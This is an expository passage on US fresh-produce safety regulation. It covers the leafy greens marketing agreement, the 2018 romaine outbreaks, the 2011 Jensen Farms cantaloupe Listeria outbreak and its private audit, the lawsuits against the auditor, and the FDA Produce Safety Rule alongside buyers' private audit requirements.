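It isn't clear that the stricter distances were better supported. The LGMA described its 400 feet as an interim distance, which suggests that its own scientists weren't sure. The ranch's 2,000 cattle wouldn't have ruled out the Paicines field under either distance, because they were grazing on open range, not kept in a feedlot. A buyer could ask for a mile and lose little, since the farmer would lose the use of the land. Unlike the British chains that had pooled their standards, some American buyers now seemed willing to compete on safety.

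### Clearing the edges of fields

The reports of wild pigs at Paicines made growers, auditors and buyers nervous about wildlife. The LGMA rules and the buyers' standards both covered keeping risky animals out of fields. On California's Central Coast, many growers came under pressure to remove the trees, shrubs and grass around their crops so that animals would have nowhere to live.

Daniel Karp and colleagues (2015), in *Comanaging Fresh Produce for Nature Conservation and Food Safety*, examined whether clearing vegetation made produce safer. They combined a detailed map of land use in the region with about 250,000 tests of produce, irrigation water and rodents for harmful E. coli, generic E. coli and Salmonella. Between 2007 and 2013, the share of produce samples with harmful E. coli rose more than tenfold, even though growers had cleared much of the vegetation. Contamination was most common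 near land suitable for grazing livestock, and the researchers found no increase near natural areas without grazing. The rise was steepest on farms where growers had removed vegetation.

The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that clearing vegetation caused the contamination. Growers who already had problems may have been more likely to clear. But a causal link is plausible, because strips of plants can filter bacteria out of runoff before it reaches a field. The study doesn't support the idea that clearing made lettuce safer, and the clearing destroyed habitat. The practice may have spread partly because auditors can see bare ground at the edge of a field much more easily than they can see bacteria.

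### Romaine in 2018 and the change to the water rules

In the spring of 2018, romaine lettuce from the area around Yuma, Arizona, caused an E. coli O157:H7 outbreak that sickened 210 people in 36 states and killed five. The outbreak caused slightly more illnesses and two more deaths than the one in 2006. Arizona's industry had operated its own version of the LGMA since 2007. The FDA found the outbreak strain in an irrigation canal near a large cattle feedlot. That fall, romaine from California sickened another 62 people, and the FDA found the strain in the sediment of a farm reservoir in Santa Barbara County.

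Both investigations pointed toward surface water, which comes from canals, rivers and reservoirs. Growers under the LGMA had always tested their water, but they could spray untreated surface water over a crop. The following April, the California board voted to stop this practice in the period before harvest, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *LGMA strengthens mandatory water practices on farms*. Trade groups supported treating surface water used overhead in the last 21 days before harvest. In FreshPlaza's *PMA and United Fresh joint comment on LGMA revisions*, Jennifer McEntire of the United Fresh Produce Association called the change "a fundamental shift."

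The LGMA's defenders can point out that the board changed its rules within months of the second outbreak, whereas the FDA had left its 1998 guide unrevised for at least a decade. In the California LGMA's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025), Matt Amaral, a vice president at the grower D'Arrigo California, calls the program's ability to move quickly a strength. But the hazard was not new, and it took more than a decade and at least two more outbreaks for the industry to turn a version of the 1998 guide's advice on doubtful water into a rule.

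Michael Taylor, a former FDA deputy commissioner for food, gives a more mixed verdict in the same annual report. He writes that the standards have "no doubt contributed to reducing food safety risks", but that preventable outbreaks continue. He wants growers to do more about cattle on nearby land and about cleaning harvest equipment, and to learn more from tests of crops before harvest. His judgment seems fair. Nobody knows how many outbreaks there would have been without the LGMA, and health agencies have become better at detecting them, so comparing the number of outbreaks before and after 2007 can't show whether it worked.

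The audit results are also inconclusive. In 2024–25, inspectors carried out 238 audits, 75 of them unannounced, and the program issued 180 citations, 57 of which concerned water. The compliance officer classed none of the citations as flagrant, and no member lost its certification. Two years earlier, there were 317 audits and one decertification, which lasted two weeks, according to Vegetable Growers News' *California LGMA releases annual report* (2023). The company involved is no longer a member. These figures might mean that members follow the rules closely, or that the program rarely imposes its heavier penalties.

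Inspectors also visit less often now. Members had about five audits a year in 2015–16, according to Food Safety Magazine's *More Citations a “Good Thing”, Says LGMA Annual Report* (2016), and the minimum is now three. The LGMA says an inspector can now cover several growers in one audit, and spends less time rereading documents that seldom change and more time in the field. If this works in practice, fewer audits could be an improvement.

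The rules are still changing. The LGMA issued a new version of its standards in October 2025, and members now contribute romaine test results to a shared, anonymous database. In April 2026 the industry opened another set of proposed water rules for comment, then extended the deadline to May 20 because growers and others wanted more time, according to Western Growers' *LGMA Metrics Comment Period Extended for 2026 Agricultural Water Metrics Update* (2026). California and Arizona also plan to adopt a single, modernized set of standards.

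In July 2026, lettuce contaminated with the parasite Cyclospora caused a large outbreak of illness. Federal officials identified lettuce grown in Mexico as the likely source, according to the California LGMA's *July 2026 Cyclospora Outbreak* (2026). The lettuce came from Taylor Farms, according to Food Safety Magazine's *With Cyclospora Lettuce Outbreak Over, Taylor Farms Speaks Up*. Taylor Farms was on the LGMA's 2025 membership list, but the agreement's certification applies only to greens grown in California. California growers plowed under a third of their crop even though nobody had implicated their lettuce, the food poisoning lawyer Bill Marler wrote in *Publisher's Platform* (2026).

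## Jensen Farms, 2011: a "superior" audit score before a deadly outbreak

The leafy greens agreement did not cover melons or Colorado farms, but a cantaloupe grower in the state who wanted to sell to a large chain usually still had to hire a private auditor. Jensen Farms, a family business in southeastern Colorado, had grown cantaloupes for twenty years with no reported food safety problems. In 2011, an auditor rated its packing house "superior" weeks before its melons caused the deadliest American outbreak of foodborne illness in more than 25 years.

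Much of what is known about the audits comes from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012). Committee staff wrote it for both parties after interviewing the growers, the auditors, the distributor and FDA officials.

Eric and Ryan Jensen, who had inherited the farm from their father, sold their melons through a distributor, Frontera Produce. One large retailer gave Frontera a list of about ten auditors it would accept. The Jensens chose PrimusLabs, which had audited the growers of three of the four fields in the 2006 spinach investigation. PrimusLabs subcontracted the audit to Bio Food Safety, a Texas company, so the person who inspected the packing house did not work for the company the retailer had approved.

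### The 2010 audit and the potato washer

On August 5, 2010, Bio Food Safety's president, Jerry Walzel, found several major and minor deficiencies in the packing house but scored it at 95 percent, a "superior" rating. At the time, the farm washed its melons and chilled them in a hydrocooler, a machine that reused its cold water. The farm added chlorine to the water to kill bacteria.

After the audit, one of the brothers told Walzel they wanted to improve their methods. According to the Jensens, Walzel called the hydrocooler a potential "hotspot" because of its recirculating water and suggested they consider other equipment. Walzel told committee staff that he didn't remember whether he had given any advice. He had done consulting work for the farm before, and an FDA official who used to be an auditor told the staff that advising a client was an inherent conflict of interest. Democrats on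 the committee presented the Jensens' version as fact, writing in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Letter to FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg* (2012) that the auditor had both recommended the flawed designs and rated them "superior".

The Jensens also took advice from a local equipment broker. They bought a used potato washer and adapted it for melons. The idea was reasonable, since the new machine sprayed the fruit with water that it didn't reuse. But the farm stopped using chlorine when it gave up the hydrocooler. The new system was supposed to include a catch pan that could take a chlorine spray, but the brothers never used the spray, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado's *Eric And Ryan Jensen Plead Guilty To All Counts*.

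Prosecutors date the new system to May 2011, while the FDA's *Environmental Assessment* (2011) dates it to July. The system was in place when Bio Food Safety returned.

### Four hours in July

James Dilorio, who had audited for the company only since March, spent about four hours at the packing house on July 25, 2011. He gave it a score of 96 percent, another "superior" rating.

The auditor recorded three major deficiencies: the unloading and packing tables had wooden surfaces, which can harbor bacteria; the handwashing stations had no hot water; and workers left doors open where pests could get in. He also noted that stickers on the pest traps were in the wrong place, that the farm had no written procedure for calibrating thermometers, and that it hadn't run background checks on its staff.

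Dilorio wrote on the front page of his report, "No anti-microbial solution is injected into the water of the wash station," but he deducted no points for it.

Anyone who read that page could have asked about the chlorine. Frontera's executive vice president, Amy Gates, had visited the farm shortly before the audit. She told committee staff that she had concentrated on its documents, mainly the format of its shipping records. Neither she nor Frontera's chief executive, Will Steele, could recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing grade to fix something.

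### Listeria in the packing house

Listeria monocytogenes is a bacterium that thrives in cold, wet, hard-to-clean places and can grow in a refrigerator. It is most dangerous to older people, people with weak immune systems and unborn babies. Before 2011, nobody had documented a Listeria outbreak from a whole raw fruit or vegetable.

On September 2, Colorado health officials told the CDC about seven patients who had eaten cantaloupe before falling ill. FDA and state inspectors arrived at the farm unannounced on September 10. According to the FDA's *Information on the Recalled Jensen Farms Whole Cantaloupes* (2011), they found Listeria on 13 of 39 swabs from the packing house and in five of ten melons from cold storage. Twelve of the 13 positive swabs came from the processing line. The farm recalled its melons on September 14.

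Every sample from the fields tested negative for Listeria, so the FDA concluded that the melons had probably become contaminated in the packing house. Water pooled on the floor beside the equipment, and workers couldn't properly clean the drain. Dirt and bits of fruit remained on parts of the potato machine even after workers had taken it apart, cleaned and sanitized it. The farm also put melons into cold storage while they were still warm from the field, which could have caused condensation that helped the bacteria grow. Investigators could not tell how the Listeria first got into the packing house. It might have come on melons from the field, on the secondhand machine, or on a truck that carried rejected melons to a cattle operation.

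The CDC's *Multistate Outbreak of Listeriosis Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms, Colorado* (2012) gives the final toll as 147 people infected in 28 states, 33 deaths and one miscarriage. Many accounts, including the House report, use the CDC's December 2011 figures of 146 infections and 30 deaths. The CDC added the extra infection after a laboratory isolated a fifth subtype of Listeria from a cantaloupe and matched it to a patient whom officials had not previously linked to the outbreak. It added the three deaths after state and local officials reviewed certificates for deaths as late as February 2012. Ten other infected people died of causes that officials did not attribute to Listeria, which may be why some news reports put the death toll closer to 40.

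### Why the missing chlorine cost no points

PrimusLabs carried out about 15,000 audits a year. A client failed if it scored below 80 percent or had a single "egregious" violation. The company told the committee that clients passed 98.1 percent of audits in 2008, 97.5 percent in 2009 and 98.7 percent in 2010.

Walzel explained to committee staff why a farm without chlorine could score 96. Under PrimusLabs' policy, he said, auditors deducted points when a practice broke an FDA regulation, but not when it departed from FDA guidance. "Guidelines are opinions," he told them, and "regulations are law." The FDA had no regulations specific to processing cantaloupes, only guidance, including a 2009 draft on melons that referred to the 1998 guide. If auditors followed the policy Walzel described, a farm could depart from the FDA's recommendations on washing melons without losing points.

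His explanation doesn't account for the whole audit. Dilorio wrote up faults involving the stickers on a pest trap and background checks on melon packers because they were part of PrimusLabs' own standard, though no federal regulation seems to have covered them. The company evidently held farms to some requirements that were not law, but it had not made the FDA's advice on washing melons one of them.

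However, PrimusLabs' president, Robert Stovicek, said the audits measured clients against "baseline industry standards" and did not push them toward best practices. He said PrimusLabs would be "a rogue element" if it held the industry to higher standards, and that it lacked the expertise to decide which practices to promote.

Jensen Farms may have fallen short of that baseline too. CCAB (2011), a board representing California's cantaloupe growers, blamed the outbreak on one grower who had not followed practices the melon industry had used for years. California growers had an interest in distinguishing their melons from Colorado's, but the board also quoted FDA officials who told reporters that the factors they found were not typical of the industry.

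When Albertsons told its suppliers in 1999 to get audits, it asked them to base their food safety work on the FDA's 1998 guide. By 2011 most big chains required their suppliers to be audited, but one of the largest auditing companies had dropped the FDA's advice from its audits. USDA's audit program still named the guide as its basis. The omission mattered at Jensen Farms because, FDA officials told the committee, the farm could likely have prevented the outbreak by following existing guidance. The FDA was judging its own advice, but that advice did cover the dirty equipment on which inspectors found Listeria.

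The outbreak led the industry to restore some of the advice. PrimusLabs revised its audit manual in November 2011, after a victim had sued the company. In the new version, PrimusLabs told auditors that farms should follow guidelines and best practices from reputable sources where these were stricter than its own scheme. Bill Marler, whose law firm represented many of the victims, quotes the manual in *Three Years Since People Died from Cantaloupe*. Retailers started testing melons for bacteria, and PrimusLabs told the committee that buyers would require auditors to swab packing houses.

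Private auditors had also given high ratings to a peanut processor and an egg producer shortly before outbreaks in 2009 and 2010 (CIDRAP News, *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*, 2012). The committee's Democrats asked the FDA to develop a model program that could become the "standard of care" for domestic auditors (Food Safety News, *Democrats Urge FDA to Reform Third Party Auditing System*). Republicans signed the report but did not join this request (Associated Press, *Food Facility Audits Largely Ignore FDA Guidance*).

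### What the auditor could have known

The auditors had a better defense than the score suggests. Dilorio saw the packing house on one day, more than six weeks before the FDA's inspectors did. PrimusLabs argued in court that nobody had hired it to test the melons or the building for bacteria. In a list of allegations that Food Safety News published as *The Primus Audit and its Failures and Victims’ Allegation* (2014), even the victims' lawyers conceded that there might have been no standing water on the day of the audit.

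Omitting chlorine was also less obviously reckless than it looks now. The *Commodity Specific Food Safety Guidelines for the Melon Supply Chain* (2005), voluntary guidelines from two trade groups, the Produce Marketing Association and the United Fresh Fruit and Vegetable Association, recommended a disinfectant in cooling water that a packing house reused. For water used only once, the guidelines accepted clean water and did not mention a disinfectant. They explained that disinfectant in the tanks where workers unload melons is mainly meant to keep the water from becoming contaminated and spreading bacteria, not to clean the fruit. Jensen Farms used municipal tap water and did not reuse it, and the FDA found no Listeria in a sample from the spray arm.

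FDA officials seem to have given the lack of chlorine more weight over time. They left it off their list of the most likely factors in October 2011, but by the time of the House report they called it one of two probable causes. Trevor Suslow, a melon safety expert at the University of California, Davis, who had contributed to the 2005 guidelines, was much more critical of the audit. In remarks that Marler quotes, he called the lack of an antimicrobial in the wash water "an instant red flag" and said he would have expected the auditor to stop the operation.

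The auditors' position on the secondhand potato washer is weaker. The same trade guidelines advised packers to use equipment that was easy to clean and to check that their brushes weren't spreading contamination. The FDA found Listeria on the machine's felt rollers. An auditor could have asked how workers would clean the machine, even without laboratory tests.

The victims' lawyers also alleged that the lack of hot water for handwashing, for which Dilorio took off 10 points, should have meant automatic failure. Marler wrote that the audit took place the day before the packing house began full production, and cited a complaint alleging that PrimusLabs' own guidelines required an auditor to stop if a plant wasn't operating normally. No court ruled on these claims. If Marler's account was correct, Dilorio had less chance to see problems that appeared only when the line was running, but also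 less reason to award a score.

Stovicek defended the audit in October 2011, telling the New York Times, "We thought he did a pretty good job" (quoted in Marler, *PrimusLabs*). Walzel argued that the FDA should have prohibited the sale of unsanitized cantaloupes. His point about the missing regulation was fair, but PrimusLabs could have added a question about wash water to its checklist without waiting for the FDA to act.

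### The growers' guilty pleas

In September 2013, prosecutors charged the Jensen brothers under the existing federal ban on selling adulterated food. The six misdemeanor counts covered six shipments, and both brothers pleaded guilty to all of them that fall.

The melons carried Listeria, which made them injurious to health, so prosecutors didn't need to show that the brothers had ignored the guidance. Court documents stated that the brothers knew poorly washed melons could carry harmful bacteria, and that the chlorine spray would have reduced the risk. The U.S. Attorney, John Walsh, said they had violated "critical FDA requirements", although the House committee had found only guidance on processing cantaloupes.

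The brothers faced up to six years in prison and $1.5 million in fines, according to CBS News' *Farmers get probation in deadly listeria outbreak*. On January 28, 2014, a magistrate judge sentenced each to five years of probation, with the first six months in home detention. Each also had to complete 100 hours of community service and pay $150,000 in restitution. Walsh explained in the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado's *Statements Regarding The Sentencing Of Eric And Ryan Jensen* that prosecutors had recommended probation because the brothers had cooperated, including by meeting with Congress and with victims. The judge said he wanted them to be able to work and pay restitution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Farmers get probation in fatal listeria outbreak*.

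The Jensens sued their auditor, PrimusLabs, for negligence, breach of contract and deceptive trade practices (van Laack, 2013, *Jensen Farms Sues Auditor PrimusLabs*). They claimed that they had pointed out the new washing system to Dilorio, and that he recorded the change without warning them of any danger. They later transferred their rights in the lawsuit to the victims.

### Whether an auditor owes consumers a duty of care

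About 65 lawsuits by victims and their families were pending in early 2014, according to Natural Products Insider. Jensen Farms was bankrupt. In 2013, victims had shared $3.8 million from settlements with the farm, Bio Food Safety and the equipment supplier. Marler wrote that the bankruptcy administrator had valued 61 of the claims at about $45.6 million. The victims therefore had good reason to pursue everyone else in the supply chain, including Frontera, the supermarkets and PrimusLabs. Marler said his firm had never sued an auditor in 20 years of outbreak cases.

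To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. PrimusLabs had a contract with the farm but not with the people who ate the melons, so it asked judges to dismiss the claims before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim. In the rulings that followed, no judge decided whether the audit was careless.

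PrimusLabs relied partly on the law of financial audits. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court limited an accountant's liability to outsiders, because a careless audit might otherwise expose the firm to claims from almost anyone who read it. The victims relied on section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American negligence law. Under that section, someone who carelessly provides a service can be liable for physical harm to other people if they should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect those people. It must also be true that the carelessness increased the risk, that the provider took over a duty its client owed to those people, or that the harm happened because somebody relied on the service.

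In *Onsager v. Frontera Produce Ltd* (2014), Magistrate Judge Jeremiah Lynch of the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana applied this section to a suit brought by the widow of a 75-year-old man who had eaten a cantaloupe from a Wal-Mart. Lynch compared PrimusLabs to an inspector who carelessly approves a telephone pole that later falls on a traveler. He reasoned that the farm had a duty to sell safe melons, that PrimusLabs had taken on part of that duty by agreeing to audit the farm, and that the farm had relied on the audit score when it sold the fruit. He set aside the accounting cases because they concerned lost money, not physical injury. He acknowledged that a duty to so many consumers could burden auditors, but presumed that they could buy insurance. His opinion was a recommendation to a district judge, who would make the final decision.

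Other judges thought that holding auditors to a duty to consumers would go too far. In Oklahoma, Judge James Payne found the link between the audit and an illness a month later too remote, according to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Underwood v. Jensen Farms*. He also wrote that the victim had not shown that a failing score would have kept the melons off the market, and that it would be "illogical" to hold auditors responsible without some control over distribution. A federal judge in Wyoming gave a similar reason. A Louisiana judge found that the audit reports were not meant to benefit consumers and that consumers had not relied on them, according to FoodNavigator's *Food safety audit firms may be held liable for consumer injuries*. He also found that PrimusLabs could not make the farm act on its recommendations, and noted that Louisiana had not adopted section 324A as a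 source of duty.

Much of the disagreement was about control. In other cases, the victims stated that Frontera would not have sold the melons if the farm had failed the audit, and Frontera agreed in its court filings, according to Marler. The Produce News' *Dismissal denied in Listeria-related Primus suits* reports that in Colorado, Judge Charles Pratt wrote that PrimusLabs "had control over when the cantaloupe would be released for sale", because nobody would sell the fruit until the audit was complete. On this reasoning, the buyers' insistence on a certificate helped create the auditor's duty to consumers. If the audit had been optional, the victims would have had a harder time connecting it to the melon they ate.

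Most of the known rulings favored the victims. In July 2014 Marler counted nine courts that had sided with them and three that had sided with PrimusLabs, though he included Lynch's recommendation in the nine and left the Louisiana case out of the three. Judges in Indiana, Maryland and Colorado then refused to dismiss claims that fall. The Indiana judge gave little weight to the Wyoming decision because it had not considered section 324A. He also cited a March 2014 order refusing to dismiss the Oklahoma case, which Payne had earlier dismissed (the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Dechow v. Frontera Produce LTD et al*).

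The rulings gave auditors a reason to check more thoroughly, and perhaps also a reason to write contracts saying that their audits were not meant to protect consumers. The food lawyer Carvajal (2014) observed in *FSMA and Auditor Liability* that an auditor's liability might depend on the purpose of the audit, and suggested that companies consider whether to state that purpose in their contracts.

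In February 2015, before any of the scheduled trials began, PrimusLabs (2015) announced that it had settled all the civil cases. The parties dismissed their claims against it with prejudice, so they could not bring them again. No jury decided whether the audit had been negligent or had caused anyone's death, and the trial judges' conflicting opinions on an auditor's duty did not bind courts in other states.

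## The federal Produce Safety Rule and the private audits that outlasted it

President Barack Obama signed the Food Safety Modernization Act in January 2011, before Jensen Farms shipped its contaminated melons that summer. The law directed the FDA to write binding safety standards for growing produce. Earlier outbreaks had built pressure for the law. Some people in the produce industry began asking for mandatory federal rules after the 2006 spinach outbreak, according to Minor and colleagues. Demand for regulation grew in 2008, when Salmonella made 1,442 people ill. Officials first blamed tomatoes and later linked the outbreak to Mexican chili peppers, so growers had reason to worry about other people's crops as well as their own.

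The FDA took almost five years to finish the regulation, known as the Produce Safety Rule. It proposed a version in January 2013, held public meetings and visited farms, and issued the final rule in November 2015, according to its fact sheet *Key Requirements* (2015). Farms that sold more than $500,000 of produce a year had to comply from January 2018, those above $250,000 from January 2019, and those above $25,000 from January 2020, according to the FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Produce Safety*. The last of these dates came more than 21 years after the 1998 guide.

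### From advice to law

The rule addresses much the same hazards as the guide, but a covered farm now has to train its workers in hygiene and take steps to stop ill people from contaminating the crop. It must clean and maintain its tools and equipment. Before harvest, it must check the field and the crop for signs of animals, and it must not harvest any produce likely to be contaminated. The FDA can enforce these requirements whether or not the farm's produce has made anyone ill.

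The FDA also states that nothing in the rule requires or encourages farms to clear field borders or destroy animal habitat. Auditors and buyers had pressured growers on California's Central Coast to do so.

Sprout growers got the strictest requirements, because seeds sprout in warm, wet conditions that also suit bacteria. Sprouts caused 43 outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Growers must test every production batch, or the water that has run through it, for dangerous bacteria, and can't sell the batch until the result is negative.

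The rule is much looser on raw manure. Farms must spread it so that it doesn't touch the produce, and must minimize contact afterward, but the FDA is still researching how many days should pass between spreading and harvest and has not set a number. Meanwhile it doesn't object if farmers follow the standards for organic farms, which call for 120 days when the crop touches the soil and 90 days when it doesn't. USDA's voluntary audit checklist sets a fixed 120 days, so it is stricter on this point than the federal regulation.

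Some practices that buyers had made routine never became law. Minor and colleagues compared the Produce Safety Rule with published audit criteria and found that retailers require a written food safety plan and a third-party audit, while the rule requires neither. A farm with no written plan automatically fails a USDA audit, but it could still comply with the rule.

### Farms and crops outside the rule

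The rule exempts farms that sell $25,000 or less of produce a year. It also exempts crops that the FDA considers rarely eaten raw, including potatoes, sweet corn, pumpkins and most dried beans. Under certain conditions, it exempts produce going to a factory that will kill the bacteria, such as a cannery.

A larger group of farms has a "qualified exemption" from most of the rule. A farm qualifies if it averages less than $500,000 in annual food sales and makes more than half of its sales directly to consumers, or to restaurants and shops in the same state or within 275 miles. A farm that sold $300,000 of lettuce a year directly to grocery stores in its own state would qualify, though it would still have to display its name and address and keep some records. The FDA can withdraw the exemption if investigators link an outbreak directly to the farm, or if conditions there threaten public health.

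These exemptions reflect what small farms can afford more than the risk to any one customer. Lettuce from a small farm isn't necessarily cleaner, although an outbreak caused by it would probably sicken fewer people.

### Nine years of changes to the water requirements

The 1998 guide was vaguest about irrigation water, which became the most troublesome part of the rule. In 2015 the FDA set two numerical standards for water quality, both based on generic E. coli, according to the agency's summary in Produce Grower, a trade magazine. The California leafy greens industry already used the same measure.

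In September 2017, before any grower of ordinary produce had to comply with the rule, the FDA proposed postponing its water requirements. It finalized the postponement in March 2019 (FDA, 2019). The two romaine outbreaks of 2018 happened between those dates, and California's industry tightened its own water rules while the federal requirements were still postponed.

The requirements for water used during and after harvest took effect for the largest farms in January 2022 and for the smallest covered farms two years later. For water used before harvest, the FDA dropped its numerical testing criteria in May 2024. Farms must instead assess their water every year, and whenever conditions change significantly, for anything likely to contaminate the crop. The FDA said the revision reflected recent science, outbreak investigations and comments on the earlier requirements. The largest farms had to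 comply from April 2025, more than 26 years after the guide recommended that growers find out where their water came from.

Farms with more than $250,000 in produce sales followed in April 2026, and those above $25,000 have until April 2027, according to Western Growers' *Food Protection Trends article on agricultural water risk assessment now published* (2026). Enforcement has started gently. After the FDA (2025) posted new information about the water requirements, the California Department of Food and Agriculture's *FDA Releases New Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) Related to Agricultural Water* described the FDA's approach as "educate before and while we regulate."

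The annual assessment resembles what the FDA wanted growers to do in 1998, except that covered farms must now do it. An assessment may well be a better way to find a cattle pasture upstream than a laboratory test taken when the water happens to be clean. But it is harder to enforce than a numeric limit, because the inspector has to judge whether the farmer's reasoning was sound.

### What buyers still demanded

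Supermarkets kept requiring audits even though a federal minimum standard might have given them a reason to stop, and the Cornell interviews for Minor and colleagues suggest some reasons why. The researchers chose nine retailers so that at least one had a store in each of the 48 contiguous states, and interviewed their produce buyers and food safety managers by phone. They stopped at nine because a larger survey would have needed clearance from the White House budget office. No single person at any company could answer all the researchers' questions. The interviews also took place about a year before the largest farms had to comply, so the answers describe the retailers' plans and expectations rather than what they did afterward.

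All nine buyers required audits, though one exempted its smallest suppliers. None was considering reducing its use of audits. Most also required audits for potatoes and beets, although the law exempts those crops. Five held large and small suppliers to the same standard, while four accepted less demanding audits from small ones.

The researchers concluded that retailers would probably keep imposing uniform requirements because working out which rules applied to which farm would take time and money. A produce manager with 200 suppliers can ask all of them for a certificate much more easily than she can check each one's average sales and distance to its customers. But uniform requirements remove much of the benefit of an exemption that Congress gave small farms.

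Sysco, a distributor that supplies restaurants and institutions, still followed a similar policy in 2026. In a letter approved in May, Sysco (2026) required produce suppliers to have an audit under a scheme on its list. Suppliers covered by the federal law had to add a section to the audit on the Produce Safety Rule or the related rule for food facilities, unless they chose PrimusGFS, a private scheme that already included the federal requirements. Farms exempt from the law could leave out that section but still needed an audit. Small and local growers could choose from a second list of less demanding schemes, which included USDA's basic audit.

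Sysco put potatoes, onions and carrots on its list of high-risk crops. It also stopped accepting audit reports from suppliers and required the auditing company to enter the results in a database run by Azzule, which makes it harder for a supplier to hide or alter a bad report. Sysco warned of a "potential disruption of business opportunities" if a supplier used an audit that the database didn't support. The letter shows a major buyer adding the federal rule to its private requirements more than eight years after the rule took effect, though one letter can't establish what the whole industry does.

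### Why buyers turned down the government's audits

USDA had offered farm audits since 2002 and later added more demanding versions that matched the federal rule, but many large buyers still preferred private audits. Adebiyi and Bourquin's *Buyers' Reluctance Toward USDA GAP Audit Programs* (2025) cites figures from the legal scholar Timothy Lytton showing that PrimusLabs, the company behind the Jensen Farms audit, performed 15,000 audits in 2016, while only 4,224 farms held certificates under government standards. These figures don't give market shares, because one farm can have several audits in a year. But by 2020, 3,882 farms were audited to USDA's standards, so the federal rule doesn't seem to have increased demand for government auditors.

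To find out why, Adebiyi and Bourquin interviewed seven retailers and food safety specialists, surveyed buyers, and then did ten more interviews. The survey produced only 34 usable responses, and many people skipped questions. Of the 25 buyers who said whether they accepted any USDA audits, 16 did and nine did not. The true acceptance rate was probably lower, because some of the mailing lists consisted of buyers who already accepted those audits. USDA's auditing agency paid for the research, which focused on how to make its audits more acceptable.

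Among the nine buyers who refused, the most common reasons were that their suppliers hadn't asked to use the audits and that the audits didn't meet their safety requirements. Many also considered the audits too lenient. In the interviews, a food safety director complained that the basic USDA report might confirm that a farm had a pest control program but include little about its records or whether it had a map of the traps. Another buyer wanted reports sooner than two or three months after an audit. Several found USDA's four programs confusing, especially Harmonized GAP Plus+, and one asked why it was called "Plus+".

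Other objections had little to do with inspection quality. A food safety director at one buyer compared a USDA audit to "inviting the police in", and preferred a private auditor who could point out problems without risk of regulatory action. USDA's auditing agency isn't a food safety regulator, so this fear was partly a misunderstanding. A food safety specialist said some buyers trusted private auditors more because those auditors were more likely to treat growers as customers, and because a grower could switch to another company. The risk of losing a grower's business can also make an auditor lenient.

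Buyers might be right that private audits are more thorough. Their reports are often longer, and some cover quality as well as safety. But Adebiyi and Bourquin note that there is little evidence that private auditors are more effective, and they call for research comparing the results of the two. PrimusLabs' high score for Jensen Farms is a reason to do that research before assuming that buyers' preference for private audits makes food safer.

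### Dozens of standards that were 95 percent the same

Growers complained about duplicate audits long before the federal rule. After each outbreak, buyers and auditors added their own requirements to the FDA's advice, until dozens of standards were in use in North America. David Gombas, a food safety official at the United Fresh Produce Association, wrote in Food Safety Magazine's *Produce GAP Standards* (2010) that a grower might have almost as many audits as customers. A grower could pass one audit and fail another the next day, he wrote, even though the checklists appeared to be more than 95 percent the same.

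The Food Safety Leadership Council, the buyers' group that wanted lettuce fields a mile from feedlots, had already tried to use its 2007 standard to reduce the number of audits its members' suppliers needed. Suppliers objected that the buyers had written the standard in secret, and the council gave up.

United Fresh organized a more open attempt in 2009. More than 30 large growers, buyers and trade groups agreed on the goal of "one audit by any credible third party, acceptable to all buyers". Over 150 volunteers went through 13 existing standards, picked out the common requirements and chose the clearest wording for each. Auditors and buyers then tested the draft at more than a dozen farms. The resulting Harmonized Standards were free for anyone to download, and they allowed small farms to explain some of their procedures aloud instead of writing them all down.

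The volunteers had agreed on common audit questions, but they couldn't agree on how companies should train auditors, score farms or decide who passed, so each auditing company kept its own methods. They also considered banning riders, the extra questions that a particular buyer adds to a checklist. But they had no authority over buyers and feared that a ban would drive buyers away, as Gombas explained in Food Safety Magazine's *Produce GAPs Harmonization* (2013). Buyers on the committee accepted the new standards "under their conditions", which for some meant a particular auditor or additional questions.

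The project also conflicted with the requirements of the Global Food Safety Initiative, which benchmarks audit schemes. Since 2008, Walmart had required its produce suppliers to be certified under a scheme the initiative recognized. The initiative evaluated how auditors worked as well as what they asked, so it couldn't recognize a list of questions alone. Some farms passed an audit under the Harmonized Standards and then learned that their customers wouldn't accept it. Two recognized schemes, GLOBALG.A.P. and SQF, agreed to build the new standards into their own. This helped those farms but created more versions of what was supposed to be a single audit.

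The initiative's guidelines required a private accreditation body to oversee auditors, so audits by USDA, which had helped write the 1998 guide, could not get full recognition, however strict they were. In 2018 USDA introduced Harmonized GAP Plus+ to qualify for a lesser status called technical equivalence. Sysco now lists it beside the private schemes, but the lack of full recognition has limited its market. Five of the nine buyers who refused USDA audits told Adebiyi and Bourquin that full recognition would encourage them to accept it.

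The effort did help some growers. About three-quarters of the audits of Wegmans' local growers in 2012 used the Harmonized Standards, according to Gombas, whose association ran the project. But in 2019 Minor and colleagues reported that many growers still had several audits a year. The duplication probably persisted mainly because the buyers who could have ended it didn't pay for most of it. A buyer who adds a question gets some extra reassurance from an audit the grower pays for. Even a buyer who accepts only one or two schemes to simplify its paperwork can force a grower with other customers to buy another certificate.

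### The cost to small farms

To prepare for an audit, a small farm may need a written plan, training, water tests and someone to keep records. Before the rule took effect, 29 percent of the smaller farms it would cover had recently had a third-party audit, less than half the share among farms with more than $5 million in produce sales. Some small farms didn't need an audit, so this gap doesn't show how many wanted to sell to supermarkets but couldn't afford to.

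Six of the buyers surveyed by Adebiyi and Bourquin expected some suppliers, particularly very small growers, to drop out if they had to pass USDA's most demanding audit. Most of the buyers who answered a question about assistance said they wouldn't offer technical or financial help. The manager of a food hub, which gathers and sells produce from local farms, said that small buyers in very rural areas didn't purchase enough for certification to pay for itself.

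USDA tried to reduce the burden in 2016 with GroupGAP, which lets small growers share a certification system. One large buyer told the researchers, "we have not seen that." The federal rule also added costs, and the FDA concluded that any increase might fall disproportionately on Native American farmers, whose average income was 30 percent below that of other farmers. This evidence suggests that private requirements undercut the government's attempt to spare small farms, though it doesn't provide an estimate of what compliance costs a typical one.

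### Whether fewer people became ill

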